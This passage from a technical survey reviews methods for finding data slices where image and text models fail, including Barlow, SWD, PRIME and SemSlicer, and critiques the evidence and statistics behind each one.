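| label purse | weak buckle feature | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
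| label monastery | weak greenery feature | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| label maillot (a swimsuit) | strong water feature | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| label baseball | weak stitching feature | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| prediction Rhodesian ridgeback (a dog) | weak dog-collar feature | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| prediction syringe | weak measurement-marks feature | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

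Singla and colleagues distinguish failures caused by spurious features from those caused by overemphasised ones. A spurious feature, such as food on a plate, often appears with the class but has no causal connection with it. An overemphasised feature does belong to the class, but the model relies on it so heavily that it fails when the feature is missing. The two kinds suggest different repairs. For the collar, which they count as spurious, they propose adding photographs of ridgebacks without one. For the buckle, which they count as overemphasised, they propose masking it in some training images so that the model has to learn other signs of a purse.

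Barlow can't make this distinction itself, and people may disagree about it. Many purses have no buckle, for example. Some of the rules also have explanations that fit neither category. Nearly all the errors on baseballs fall where the stitching feature is weak, but some of those photographs may show the ball too small for anyone to see the stitches. Labels can also cause errors. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) points out that ImageNet has two classes called "maillot". Confusion between them could account for much of the 66% error rate, and more photographs with varied backgrounds wouldn't fix that confusion.

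To see how often Barlow finds something, Singla and colleagues took the leaf with the highest importance value in each class and checked whether it passed both thresholds. The table gives the share of the 1,000 classes in which it did.

| Model under study | Tree depth | Grouped by label | Grouped by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.596 | 0.211 |
| Ordinary | 3 | 0.900 | 0.649 |
| Robust | 1 | 0.977 | 0.787 |
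| Robust | 3 | 0.899 | 0.804 |

The higher shares for the robust model partly reflect its larger number of errors. For instance, it gets 73% of the purses wrong, compared with 31% for the ordinary model. An increase of 10 percentage points is easier to reach from a moderate base rate than from a very low one. Singla and colleagues report that trees for the robust model also have a larger gain in ALER when the base rates are similar, which makes sense because the features come from a robust network. Deeper trees always increased the gain in ALER, but for the robust model grouped by label, the share of classes with a valid leaf fell from 0.977 to 0.899. A tree with three levels can spread the errors over eight leaves, so the top leaf may no longer cover 20% of them.

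### Whether people can name the features

Singla and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to describe 1,200 visualisations, covering ten features for each of 60 classes under each of the two groupings. Equal numbers of classes came from the top, middle and bottom of the error ranking. The 312 workers gave 5,971 answers, nearly always five per visualisation.

For over 800 of the features, the average ratings for ease of description and for confidence were above 3 out of 5. Workers called the heatmap the most useful aid in 43% of the answers, the feature attack in 18% and both together in 32%. In the remaining 7%, they found neither useful.

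These ratings measure whether workers felt able to describe a feature, not whether they agreed on what it was. Workers found one feature for scuba divers easy to describe, but different workers called it "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face". Singla and colleagues measured agreement by the similarity of the words in the descriptions, on a scale where 1 means the same. They give scores for five easy features and five difficult ones, and the average for the longer descriptions is 0.42 in both sets. Ten selected examples are weak evidence, but they give no sign that features rated easy to describe have a clear meaning.

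The second study involved 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft, who each spent an hour looking for the causes of a robust model's errors. Each person examined two groups of images. The first came from a set of five whose main features crowd workers had found easy to describe, and the second was chosen at random. Ten people could describe the features of both groups, and four could describe the features of only one. Some of these four saw two or more concepts in a feature, such as sky and wires, and some couldn't tell how an image's appearance related to the feature's value. More people would probably have had trouble if both groups had been chosen at random.

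The participants found surprising patterns. One concluded that a feature used for seat belts actually detected hair, and another noticed that the model used the same features for zebra patterns and spatulas. Collecting more data was the most popular remedy. Participants rated the method highly overall, but the study didn't compare it with another tool or test whether the proposed remedies would reduce errors.

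### Testing the rules

Barlow's published rules come from the ImageNet training set, because the validation set has only 50 images per class. Barlow uses the same images to choose the feature, set the cut-off and measure the error rate, so some rules for classes with few errors are likely to be accidents. For example, in a class with 1,300 images and 65 errors, a leaf with 93 images and 14 errors would pass both thresholds. Only about one random group of that size in 10,000 would contain so many errors, but Barlow searches 2,048 features with many possible cut-offs each. Chance can't explain the purse rule, because the error rate of a random group of about 615 purses would rarely differ from the base rate by more than 4 points, and this group's differs by 11.

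The model under study also learned from these images, so its errors on them may differ from its errors on new ones. The validation set is too small to check this. If the purse rule held exactly, the 50 validation images would divide into groups of about 24 and 26 whose error rates differ by 21 points, with a standard error of 13 points. A proper check would need a few hundred new purse images, but it would be easy to run because the robust network can compute the buckle feature for any photograph.

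*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) tested Barlow on classifiers with planted failures, using held-out images. The classifiers were trained to detect squares in generated pictures of simple shapes, with wrong labels on certain kinds of training picture, such as those with both a square and a circle. A failure counted as found if the returned groups that lay at least 80% inside it together covered at least 80% of it. Barlow found 43% of the planted failures, while three methods that group images by their whole embeddings found between 64% and 88%. Only 3% of Barlow's groups were false discoveries, though this figure leaves out the runs in which it found nothing.

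On real photographs, with both requirements relaxed to 50%, Barlow found 9% of the planted failures, compared with 14% to 48% for the other methods. One possible reason is that its features come from a different network than the model being studied. On the artificial pictures, Plumb and colleagues found that the properties defining a failure affected methods using another network's features more than methods using the studied model's own. For example, if no unit of the robust network separates zebras from other animals, a short tree can't isolate them. The planted failures were caused by wrong labels and may differ from natural ones, so 9% isn't an estimate of how many natural failures Barlow finds.

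A rule that holds on new images still shows only a correlation. Purses without buckles might also tend to be soft, partly hidden or photographed from further away, and any of these could be what causes the failures. Singla and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose causal tests as future work. One could remove the buckles from photographs of purses and run the model again, much as Errudite's users rewrote passages.

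Neuhaus and colleagues ran a related test in the other direction, looking for real images that show a suspected spurious feature without the object. They found photographs of bird feeders with no hummingbird that a robust classifier and three ordinary ones all labelled "hummingbird". Some showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class. This supports using a robust network to find attributes that matter to other models. It doesn't show how often a feeder causes this error, because the researchers kept only images that all four classifiers mislabelled as "hummingbird".

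### Whether one unit has one meaning

The practitioner who saw both sky and wires in a feature had met a known problem, which is that one unit can respond to several concepts. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) give an example from the same layer of an ordinary ResNet-50, where unit 1660 responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. A rule based on such a unit would have no short description that covers all its images. They split such units in two by tracing which inputs from the previous layer mattered for each concept.

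One explanation for mixed units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting them overlap. Adversarial training may make units look clearer by reducing superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) found such a reduction in small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. For real image networks, it had only an indirect measure, which also suggested a reduction. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) trained an artificial network on 30 strong and 70 weak features, and under adversarial training the network dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. However, the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so real features may not separate so neatly.

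Other evidence points the opposite way for deep layers, and Barlow takes its features from the deepest. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimated the number of features in each layer of a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of Barlow's network. Adversarial training reduced the number by up to half in the early layers but increased it up to fourfold in the deep ones. The effect also depended on the difficulty of the task and the size of the network. None of these experiments had people interpret single units.

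In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people example images that raise or lower a unit's activation, then asked which of two new photographs raised it more. Artificial examples, similar in purpose to Barlow's feature attacks, helped much more for a robust ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one. Real photographs still helped more than artificial images, and people who saw them scored about 80% on all nine models, compared with 50% for guessing.

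These scores were for photographs with extreme values. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme ones for two non-robust models, performance fell sharply. This is a concern for Barlow, whose rules often depend on values near the middle of the range. In the purse example, 47% of the images fall below the cut-off, but the visual aids show only the top of the range. Adding images from just above and just below the cut-off would help people see what the rule separates.

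A unit that mixes concepts across ImageNet can still be useful if it has one meaning within the group that Barlow is examining. In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), Singla and Feizi had people look at a few of the images that activated a robust unit most and judge whether it responded to the object itself or to something spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended this to five units for each of the 1,000 classes. People judged that the unit responded to the object in 4,370 of the 5,000 class-unit pairs and to something spurious in the other 630. On further images of the same class, these judgments held for 96% of the object pairs and 87% of the spurious pairs, so most of these units seem to keep their meaning within a class.

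Neuhaus and colleagues found that some of the same units were marked as part of the object for one class and as spurious for another, and the images for the two classes looked quite different. A unit's name for one class therefore shouldn't be reused for another. They also found that the five leading units for hummingbirds all picked out similar images and missed the bird feeder. Combinations of units, chosen to capture different kinds of variation within the class, did reveal the feeder.

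## Systematic Weakness Detector and PRIME: attributes written by vision-language models

Barlow's columns have no names, and Pandora's crowd workers cost money for every photograph. A vision-language model can avoid both problems. It is trained on pictures paired with text, so it can judge whether a phrase such as "a street at night" fits a photograph. An engineer with thousands of unlabelled street photographs could have such a model mark each one as day or night and as rainy or dry. Any method that searches columns can then look for "night and rain" in the resulting table.

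Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) present a method of this kind, the Systematic Weakness Detector (SWD), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. PRIME (2023) also tags the images first but doesn't need the user to supply a list of attributes.

### Building the table

In SWD, people choose the attributes before the search. Safety experts for cars and trains describe the conditions in which a system must work in a document called an operational design domain. For pedestrians, Gannamaneni and colleagues drew on a published list of such conditions and chose age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour and blur, with two values each. They added size and, where the data allowed, whether something hides part of the person. People write the list without looking at the errors, so it meets the condition that Repantis and colleagues set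 for a fair audit.

SWD uses CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, to fill in most of the attribute values. CLIP turns images and phrases into embeddings in the same space, where a phrase is close to the images it describes. SWD uses it to choose the value of each attribute that best fits an image. People check only a sample of 60 images for each value.

SliceLine then searches the table for rules with one or two conditions. The table has so few columns that Gannamaneni and colleagues left out SliceLine's pruning. In most of their experiments, a slice's error rate had to be at least 1.5 times the base rate.

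### How wrong labels hide a slice

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 photographs show a cyclist, and the model under study is wrong on 50% of these and 10% of the rest. The tagger correctly labels 90% of the cyclist photographs and wrongly labels 10% of the others as showing a cyclist.

| Photographs | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| tagged, with a cyclist | 180 | 90 | 0.50 |
| tagged, without a cyclist | 980 | 98 | 0.10 |
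| all tagged | 1,160 | 188 | 0.16 |
| all untagged | 8,840 | 892 | 0.10 |

The error rate among photographs tagged as showing a cyclist is 16%, not far above the base rate of 11%, because false tags outnumber true ones by more than five to one. This effect is much smaller for a common attribute. If half of the photographs showed a cyclist, the same tagger would give an error rate of 46%.

To correct the rate, SWD needs two shares that people can estimate from a sample. Let p₁ be the share of tagged photographs that really show a cyclist (180/1,160 = 0.155), and p₀ the share of untagged ones that really don't (8,820/8,840 = 0.998). Let e₁ and e₀ be the observed error rates on tagged and untagged photographs. If x is the true error rate with a cyclist and y is the true rate without one, then

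e₁ = p₁x + (1 − p₁)y and e₀ = (1 − p₀)x + p₀y.

Solving for x gives the correction:

x = (p₀e₁ − (1 − p₁)e₀) / (p₁ + p₀ − 1).

With these numbers, x is (0.998 × 0.162 − 0.845 × 0.101) / 0.153, or 0.50. The denominator is the difference between the shares of cyclists among tagged and untagged photographs. If this difference is close to zero, the tag carries almost no information, and SWD discards the slice as invalid.

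The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimate of p₁. In a sample of 60 tagged photographs, about 9 would show a cyclist. If the sample happened to contain 12, the formula would give an error rate of 0.41, and if it contained 6, the rate would be 0.73. For rules with two conditions, SWD multiplies the estimates for the single conditions, which also assumes that the tagger's mistakes on the two attributes are unrelated.

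SWD runs SliceLine once with the observed error rates and once with the corrected ones, then merges the two lists.

### Tests with known attributes

Gannamaneni and colleagues first tried SWD on a synthetic table with 200,000 rows and nine attributes, each with two values. Four of the attributes applied to only about 5% of the rows. About 30 of the 162 possible slices were weak. They then replaced the true values with noisy ones at three levels of quality, 100 times each. When the noisy values were good, SWD found nearly the same slices as a search using the true values. When they were worse, the search that used only observed error rates missed many weak slices. The merged list recovered far more of them but also included a few false ones.

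This test favours the correction because the noise was random and unrelated to the model's errors. The lowest quality level is also odd. Gannamaneni and colleagues drew the precision for one value from 0.1 to 0.4 and for the other from 0.3 to 0.6. The two add up to 1 or less, so a row with the tag is less likely to have the attribute than a row without it. The formula can reverse such a signal, but an engineer who saw it in a sample would replace the tagger.

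The second test used CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity portraits with human-annotated attributes. The model under study was an image classifier, and the correct output for every portrait was "person". The classifier was right for 94.4% of the portraits, and its wrong outputs included "artifact" and "pompadour". SWD used CLIP's labels for nine attributes, such as hats, beards and glasses. The table compares the error rates for SWD's top seven slices with those from the human annotations.

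| Slice | Observed | Corrected | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| hat, no beard | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| hat, not smiling | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| hat, female | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| hat, young | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| hat, no glasses | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| hat, no goatee | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| hat, not bald | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

The list includes the six worst slices found by searching the human annotations, so SWD found the right problem. The classifier probably treated the hat as the main object. Most of the slices repeat one finding, as in Slice Finder's results for married people. Nearly everyone in a hat counts as "not bald", so "female" is the only second condition that adds much.

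The correction also led SWD to discard a misleading slice as invalid. Without the correction, the top slice was "hat and pale skin", but CLIP is poor at recognising pale skin.

The corrected error rates are less reliable than the choice of slices. The correction moved five of the seven rates closer to the truth, but it overshot on six, and the average gap fell only from 16 points to 10. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating an error rate is safer than underestimating it. That is reasonable for a first warning, but a developer choosing between several repairs needs rates that can be compared.

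### When the tagger and the model fail on the same images

The correction assumes that the model does equally well on the cyclists the tagger found and those it missed, and that false tags fall on ordinary photographs. Blur and darkness can break these assumptions by causing errors in both the tagger and the model.

Suppose instead that the model is wrong on 10% of the 10,000 photographs, whether or not they show a cyclist. Suppose also that false tags tend to fall on blurred photographs, so the model is wrong on 15% of the 980 falsely tagged ones. The error rate on all tagged photographs is then 14%. The correction turns this into 41% because it assigns the whole excess to the 180 photographs that do show cyclists, so a harmless slice appears to have four times the base error rate.

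This may be why the correction overshot on CelebA. The full formula has two more terms for this kind of dependence, and Gannamaneni and colleagues report some dependence in their experiments. But SWD leaves the terms out because estimating them would require a lot of manual labelling.

Shared failures are likely in object detection. *HiBug2* compared the worst tenth of slices for several models on the same data, and the lists overlapped by 86% on average for four object detectors, 73% for models that estimate a person's pose, and 31% for three image classifiers. The tagger was not one of these models, but if four detectors have trouble with the same images, another vision model may well too.

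HiBug2 treats tagging errors as less serious, arguing that a few wrong tags are unlikely to change a slice's average. This holds for common attributes, as in the example where half of the photographs showed a cyclist. But when an attribute is rare, even a small rate of false tags can leave a slice with more false members than true ones.

### Pedestrians in three datasets

Gannamaneni and colleagues also applied SWD to models that find pedestrians in street and railway scenes. They cropped each pedestrian from the images and discarded the smallest crops, partly because neither CLIP nor people could label them reliably. Small pedestrians are often far away and so less urgent for a driver, but some crops are small because something hides most of the body. Discarding small crops therefore excludes some of the people a detector is most likely to miss.

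The table gives the worst slice that SWD reported for each dataset. The base error rates follow from the reported differences.

| Dataset | Worst slice | Pedestrians | Base error rate | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k (roads) | not blurred, partly hidden | 319 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Cityscapes (roads) | adult, dark skin | 690 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| RailSem19 (railways) | young, dark skin | 173 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

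The results for skin colour matter a great deal if they are real, but the labels behind them are unreliable. In samples checked by people, CLIP's "dark skin" label was right 55% of the time on Cityscapes and 56% on RailSem19, and its "young" label was right 42% of the time on RailSem19. CLIP had done well on portraits in earlier work by some of the same researchers, but worse on pedestrians in poor light or unusual poses.

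The corrected rates also contradict one another. On Cityscapes, an error rate of 10.5% on 690 dark-skinned adults implies 72 missed people, but SWD's corrected rate for all 997 dark-skinned pedestrians, including those adults, is 5.9%, which implies only 59. The rate of exactly 1.00 on RailSem19 may also mean that the correction went too far. These slices are leads, and someone should label the pedestrians by hand before drawing conclusions. This would be affordable because a dataset has only a few thousand pedestrians.

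### PRIME: tagging first, with an open vocabulary

In PRIME, the tagger's vocabulary takes the place of the experts' list. Rezaei and colleagues use the Recognize Anything Model (RAM), which writes tags such as "grass", "walking" or "zoo" for any photograph. The search has four steps:

1. RAM tags every image in the dataset.
2. For each class, such as "fox", PRIME drops rare tags, which leaves about 100.
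3. It tries every combination of up to four tags. It keeps those that match enough images and on which accuracy is well below the average for the class. In the main experiment, the limits were 30 images and 30 percentage points.
4. It keeps only minimal combinations, in which removing any tag raises accuracy by at least 10 points for a pair, 5 for a set of three and 2.5 for a set of four.

On Living17, a set of 88,400 photographs of 17 kinds of animal, the search took under five minutes and found 132 failure modes. Most combined two or more tags. For example, the classifier was right on 86% of all ape photographs but only 42% of those tagged "black", "hang" and "branch". On unseen photographs, accuracy was between 69% and 73% with any one of these tags, about 55% with any two and 41% with all three.

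PRIME does not correct for multiple testing, and 100 tags give about four million combinations for each class, though most match too few images. A random set of 30 ape photographs would show a 30-point drop in accuracy about once in 70,000 draws, so a few of the combinations could pass by chance. Rezaei and colleagues therefore tested the failure modes on unseen photographs. On Living17, 86% of the failure modes had accuracy at least 25 points below the class average. On a CelebA classifier that separates young people from old, 79% had a drop of at least 20 points.

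RAM's tags also determined which unseen photographs were used, so any consistent mistake in the tags would affect the test too. The test shows that the model does badly on images that RAM tags as "black, hang, branch", but a person might not choose the same images from those words. For example, the classifier was right on 90% of cats overall but on only 29% of those tagged "tiger" and "walk", and "zoo" was another failure mode. If these photographs really show tigers, the dataset's labels are wrong and the classifier may be right.

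Rezaei and colleagues also tested failure modes on generated images, so that RAM played no part in choosing them. For most classes, they took two failure modes and two combinations of tags on which the classifier had been perfect. ChatGPT turned each into a caption, and an image generator made 50 pictures from each caption. The classifier did worse on the pictures from failure modes, so the words alone were enough to reproduce some of the difficulty. But ordinary generated pictures of the same animals would have been a better baseline than the easiest groups they could find.

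Rezaei and colleagues designed PRIME as an alternative to methods that first cluster images by their embeddings and then look for a description of each cluster. They argue that images with the same attributes are often far apart in the embedding space. In CelebA, two portraits that shared at least five attributes were further apart than a random pair 34% of the time. The figure would be 50% if sharing attributes made no difference. PRIME's descriptions also fitted their images better than those of Domino, a clustering method. Vision-language models scored the fit, so this comparison too depends on how well such models match words to images.

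### Causes that are not on the list

Like any method that searches a table's columns, these methods miss causes that the table doesn't record. On the CelebA portraits, Gannamaneni and colleagues also ran Spotlight, which groups images using the tested model's embeddings and errors. Its worst group held 4,050 portraits with an error rate of 92%, compared with 69% for women in hats. The rate is higher partly because Spotlight looks for errors directly. But the group overlapped only partly with the worst slices from the human annotations, so it may reflect something outside the nine attributes. Gannamaneni and colleagues couldn't tell what it was from the images.

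One response is to have a language model write the list. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) prompts a model for 15 to 25 risky slices for detecting pedestrians in German cities. The slices must have definitions that simple signals, such as timestamps and image statistics, can approximate. A timestamp can separate night from day without a tagger, so errors in that label are unlikely to depend on how hard the image is.

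HiBug2 has GPT propose attributes in two ways. It shows GPT pairs of images and asks how they differ, and it asks what could make the task difficult. GPT then tags every image, which takes about half an hour for 10,000 images with 50 queries running at once. One proposed attribute, which an expert on bears might not have thought to list, was whether a man-made object is visible. It revealed that BLIP, another vision-language model, tends to mistake black bears for sloth bears when something like a zoo fence is in the picture.

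A longer list also produces more slices than a person can easily review. For one classifier of five kinds of bear, HiBug2 reported 1,086 slices with three attributes. A slice needed only ten images and an accuracy at least 20 points below average. With an overall error rate of about 22%, roughly one in twenty ten-image slices with no real weakness would pass by chance. The slices were still useful for choosing training data. Adding 500 images that matched the worst slices raised accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, while adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7%.

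Tags also lose the relations between things: "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" don't show whether the person is hiding the bicycle or the bicycle is hiding the person. *GH-ESD* therefore has a language model propose whole statements, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model answers "yes" or "no" for each object, and the probability it gives to "yes", relative to "no", is the score, between 0 and 1.

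Applying SWD's correction to GH-ESD would take more than 12,000 judgements, because someone would have to check 60 images with and 60 without each of its 102 statements. GH-ESD instead tests whether the error rate rises with the score. It sorts the objects that score above 0.5, fits a line within each of many overlapping windows, and accepts the statement if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. Taking the steepest of many slopes makes false discoveries more likely, since a window may hold as few as five objects. A version that uses rank correlation and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure did about as well and seems safer. Neither version removes the dependence between tagger and model. If the tagger gives higher scores to large, clear objects, which are also easier for the model, the trend could hide a real failure.

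To test the method, three experts defined 21 kinds of detection failure. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these kinds and to 21 kinds of segmentation failure. On average, 73% of the ten objects GH-ESD ranked highest for a detection failure belonged to it, compared with 63% for HiBug2. GH-ESD's 102 statements covered 90% of the failures the experts defined, while HiBug2's 3,666 combinations of tags covered 71%. A language model judged the matches. The benchmark is cleaner than real data, because its makers replaced every prediction outside the defined failures with the right answer.

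The same paper compared taggers on a harder set of images. SigLIP, which compares embeddings as CLIP does, reached a precision of 0.51. Two models that reason about the image and the question together, Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o, reached 0.69 and 0.71. Newer taggers would probably reduce the errors that SWD had to correct, but they also have weaknesses. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trained one model to ask questions that another model answers incorrectly. The questioner found 126 failures, including some in 11 kinds of skill that no other method had tested. The best alternative found 109 failures.

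*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) starts from the errors. For each class, it subtracts the average embedding of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones. It then retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences closest to this difference from a collection of captions or radiologists' reports, and a language model uses them to suggest which attributes the misclassified images lack. For X-rays of collapsed lungs, the sentences mentioned chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A classifier that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. This approach can find attributes that no expert listed, but its error rates need checking on fresh data.

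Another way to avoid a tagger is to make images that have the attribute. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave a language model tools to generate and edit pictures and to run the model under study on them. The agent proposes an attribute, compares the model's scores on new pictures with and without it, and revises its proposal if the scores don't differ enough. It usually stops after two to four rounds. It found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom behind them, and that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The method works only if the generator draws what the prompt describes. Generated pictures also can't show how common a failure is, so a developer would still need real photographs to measure how often YOLOv8 misses people away from crosswalks.

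## SemSlicer and its successors: groups of text described in plain language

A language model can supply missing attributes for text, much as a vision-language model does for photographs. Errudite's queries couldn't pick out sarcastic questions, but a language model can apply a condition written as an ordinary sentence, such as "the question involves sarcasm". It labels each example yes or no, and the examples labeled yes form the slice.

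*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces SemSlicer, a tool that works this way, using the example of a classifier that detects toxic comments. Its developer notices that it has marked a few harmless comments about Muslims as toxic, and wants to know whether this happens often. A search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss comments that mention only Turkey or Saudi Arabia. Longer lists of keywords help, but they take a lot of work. In a set of hotel reviews, the word "location" picked out only 6% of the reviews about location. Yang and colleagues read 30% of those reviews and wrote a longer pattern, which still found only 65%.

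### From a criterion to a slice

The user gives SemSlicer a dataset and a criterion, such as "Muslim". The tool then takes up to six steps:

1. It turns the criterion into a question. For a short criterion, it can use a template that asks whether the text is related to it. For a longer one, a language model writes the question.
2. A language model can suggest a better question, and the user can edit it.
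3. SemSlicer picks a few texts from the dataset as examples, either at random or from different clusters so that they vary.
4. A language model labels the examples "yes" or "no".
5. If nearly all the examples have the same label, a language model can write more to balance them.
6. A small language model receives the question and the examples, and labels every text in the dataset.

In the experiments, the small model was Flan-T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters. The much larger GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions and, in some versions, labelled the eight examples. This keeps costs down because the expensive model never has to process the whole dataset.

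Yang and colleagues tested nine versions of SemSlicer on 26 slices with known members, drawn from four datasets. For five of these versions, the table gives the average F1 score and the estimated cost of finding one slice among 6,000 comments.

| Question | Examples | Average F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | none | 63.0% | $0.26 |
| Template | labelled by the small model | 69.7% | $1.68 |
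| Template | labelled by GPT-4 Turbo | 71.6% | $1.69 |
| Edited by a person | none | 71.9% | $8.13 |
| Edited by a person | labelled by GPT-4 Turbo | 75.9% | $9.56 |

Crowd workers would have cost about $432. Both language models are now old, and newer ones would probably be more accurate.

The scores behind these averages vary widely. Several versions scored above 95% on comments about Black people in one dataset, but none scored above 33% on comments about men in another, where such comments made up 2.5% of the texts. Some of SemSlicer's apparent mistakes may be correct. Yang and colleagues read 40 texts that SemSlicer had included in four slices but crowd workers had not, and argue that 24 of them belong there. In one recurring case, a comment mentions a church but not Christians, and whether it is "related to Christians" depends on what the user means.

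### How wording moves the boundary

Small changes in the question can greatly change the slice, even when the criterion stays the same. For comments about immigrants, the template scored 80.0%, a question written by GPT-4 Turbo scored 94.5%, and GPT-4 Turbo's revision of the template scored 21.9%. For hotel reviews about price, a revision lowered the score from 95.9% to 24.4%. When Yang and colleagues had the model write its questions five times, the F1 score for a single slice varied by up to 14 points.

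A criterion alone therefore doesn't define a slice. To make the slice reproducible, a developer has to keep the exact question, the examples and the version of the model that did the labelling. It would also help to label a sample using two or three wordings of the question and read the texts that get different labels.

Imperfect slices can still reveal failures. Measured on the slices' known members, the models under study did significantly worse than average on 7 of the 26 slices. With the template and examples labelled by GPT-4 Turbo, SemSlicer identified all seven and wrongly flagged one other. But it understated some of the gaps. In one dataset, the toxicity model's accuracy on comments about gay people was 10.7 points below average, compared with 5.7 points below on SemSlicer's version of the slice.

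The false alarm probably arose because SemSlicer included comments about trans people in its slice of comments about gay people. In HateCheck, a set of test comments for hate-speech detectors, the model was right on 70.6% of comments about gay people, slightly above its average, but on only 63.8% of the comments that SemSlicer selected. The model did much worse on comments about trans people. If SemSlicer had selected all the comments about both groups, its F1 score would have been about 70% and the model's accuracy about 63%, both close to the reported figures. A developer who trusted the slice would have collected more data about gay people rather than trans people.

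In the one case study, a researcher was comparing language models' judgements of social behaviour with those of people from different groups. The researcher first asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained gendered pronouns. After seeing them, the researcher realised that the interesting texts were those about imbalances of power. SemSlicer produced three new slices in seven minutes, and the researcher agreed with most of the labels. On texts about imbalances related to age, the model agreed most with millennials and much less with people over 40, a pattern the researcher had not seen in the dataset as a whole. This is one person's experience, and nobody checked the pattern on other texts.

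In all these tests, someone had to supply the criterion. SemSlicer can show whether a suspected weakness is real, but it doesn't look for weaknesses that nobody suspects. Yang and colleagues recommend using other methods to generate the hypotheses.

### Asking a language model for the hypotheses

Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, automate this step. They look for what makes questions hard for language models in general, using the answers of 3,811 to 5,000 models. To turn the answers into a difficulty score, they use the Rasch model from educational testing. It gives the probability that a language model answers a question correctly as

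P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))),

where θ is the language model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. If the question is 1.5 units harder than that, the probability falls to 18%.

Cui and colleagues split the questions into three parts. They repeatedly showed Gemini 3.1 Pro some hard and easy questions from the first part and asked what distinguished them. They then merged similar suggestions and had a second model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, judge which ones applied to each question. They used the second part to select the suggestions that best predicted difficulty, and the third to test them.

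On the unseen questions, the selected suggestions explained 37% of the variance in difficulty for school maths problems, 58% for logic puzzles, and only 9% for Winogrande, where the task is to work out which of two things a sentence refers to. An older approach that groups the questions before describing the groups did as well on the maths problems but worse on the logic puzzles (49%), and on Winogrande it did no better than guessing the average.

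The most useful suggestion for the maths problems was that intermediate results feed into later calculations. This applied to 51% of the problems, which were 1.5 units harder than the others. Another suggestion, that the official answer is wrong, applied to only 1% of the problems, but these were 3.7 units harder. Wrong official answers are faults in the test, and a search for the models' weaknesses would otherwise have counted them as failures.

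Cui and colleagues also edited questions to test whether the suggestions described causes. Edits meant to make maths problems harder lowered the average accuracy of a group of smaller models from 45% to 30%, and edits meant to make them easier raised it from 26% to 58%. The experiment didn't include unrelated edits for comparison. But editing alone would be unlikely to lower accuracy in one case and raise it in the other, so the result is fairly good evidence that the edited properties matter.

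### Sorting questions by skill

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, organise a whole benchmark, or standard set of test questions, before looking at the model's errors. Their method builds a tree of skills:

1. A language model writes a short description of the skill that each question tests, leaving out the question's specific content.
2. Another model turns each description into an embedding.
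3. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into groups with similar skills, then divides each group again, until every group holds one question.
4. Starting from the smallest groups, a language model names each group by summarising the names of those inside it.

EvalTree then works down from the top, testing whether the model's accuracy in each group is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a group only if all its larger subgroups also fall below the threshold. Otherwise it examines the subgroups separately. So if a model is good at basic arithmetic but bad at abstract algebra, EvalTree doesn't stop at "algebra" the way Slice Finder stops at "rain". On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyse shapes.

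To check the weak groups, Zeng and colleagues placed unseen questions in the tree by comparing the embeddings of their skills. Accuracy on the questions that landed in weak groups was generally below the threshold, even when the questions came from a different benchmark. This check matters because EvalTree does not correct for the number of groups it tests. Training on practice problems aimed at the weak groups also improved Llama 3.1 8B's maths accuracy 2.5 times as much as training on the same number of general maths problems.

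Each question has only one place in the tree, so a problem that needs both geometry and probability counts towards only one of them. A weakness shared by many branches, such as trouble with long questions, could remain split among them. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) allows groups to overlap. A strong model, such as GPT-4o, solves each question step by step and lists the skill used in each step under several names, from specific to general. The question then belongs to one slice for each name. Specific names give precise slices, while general names give slices large enough to estimate accuracy reliably.

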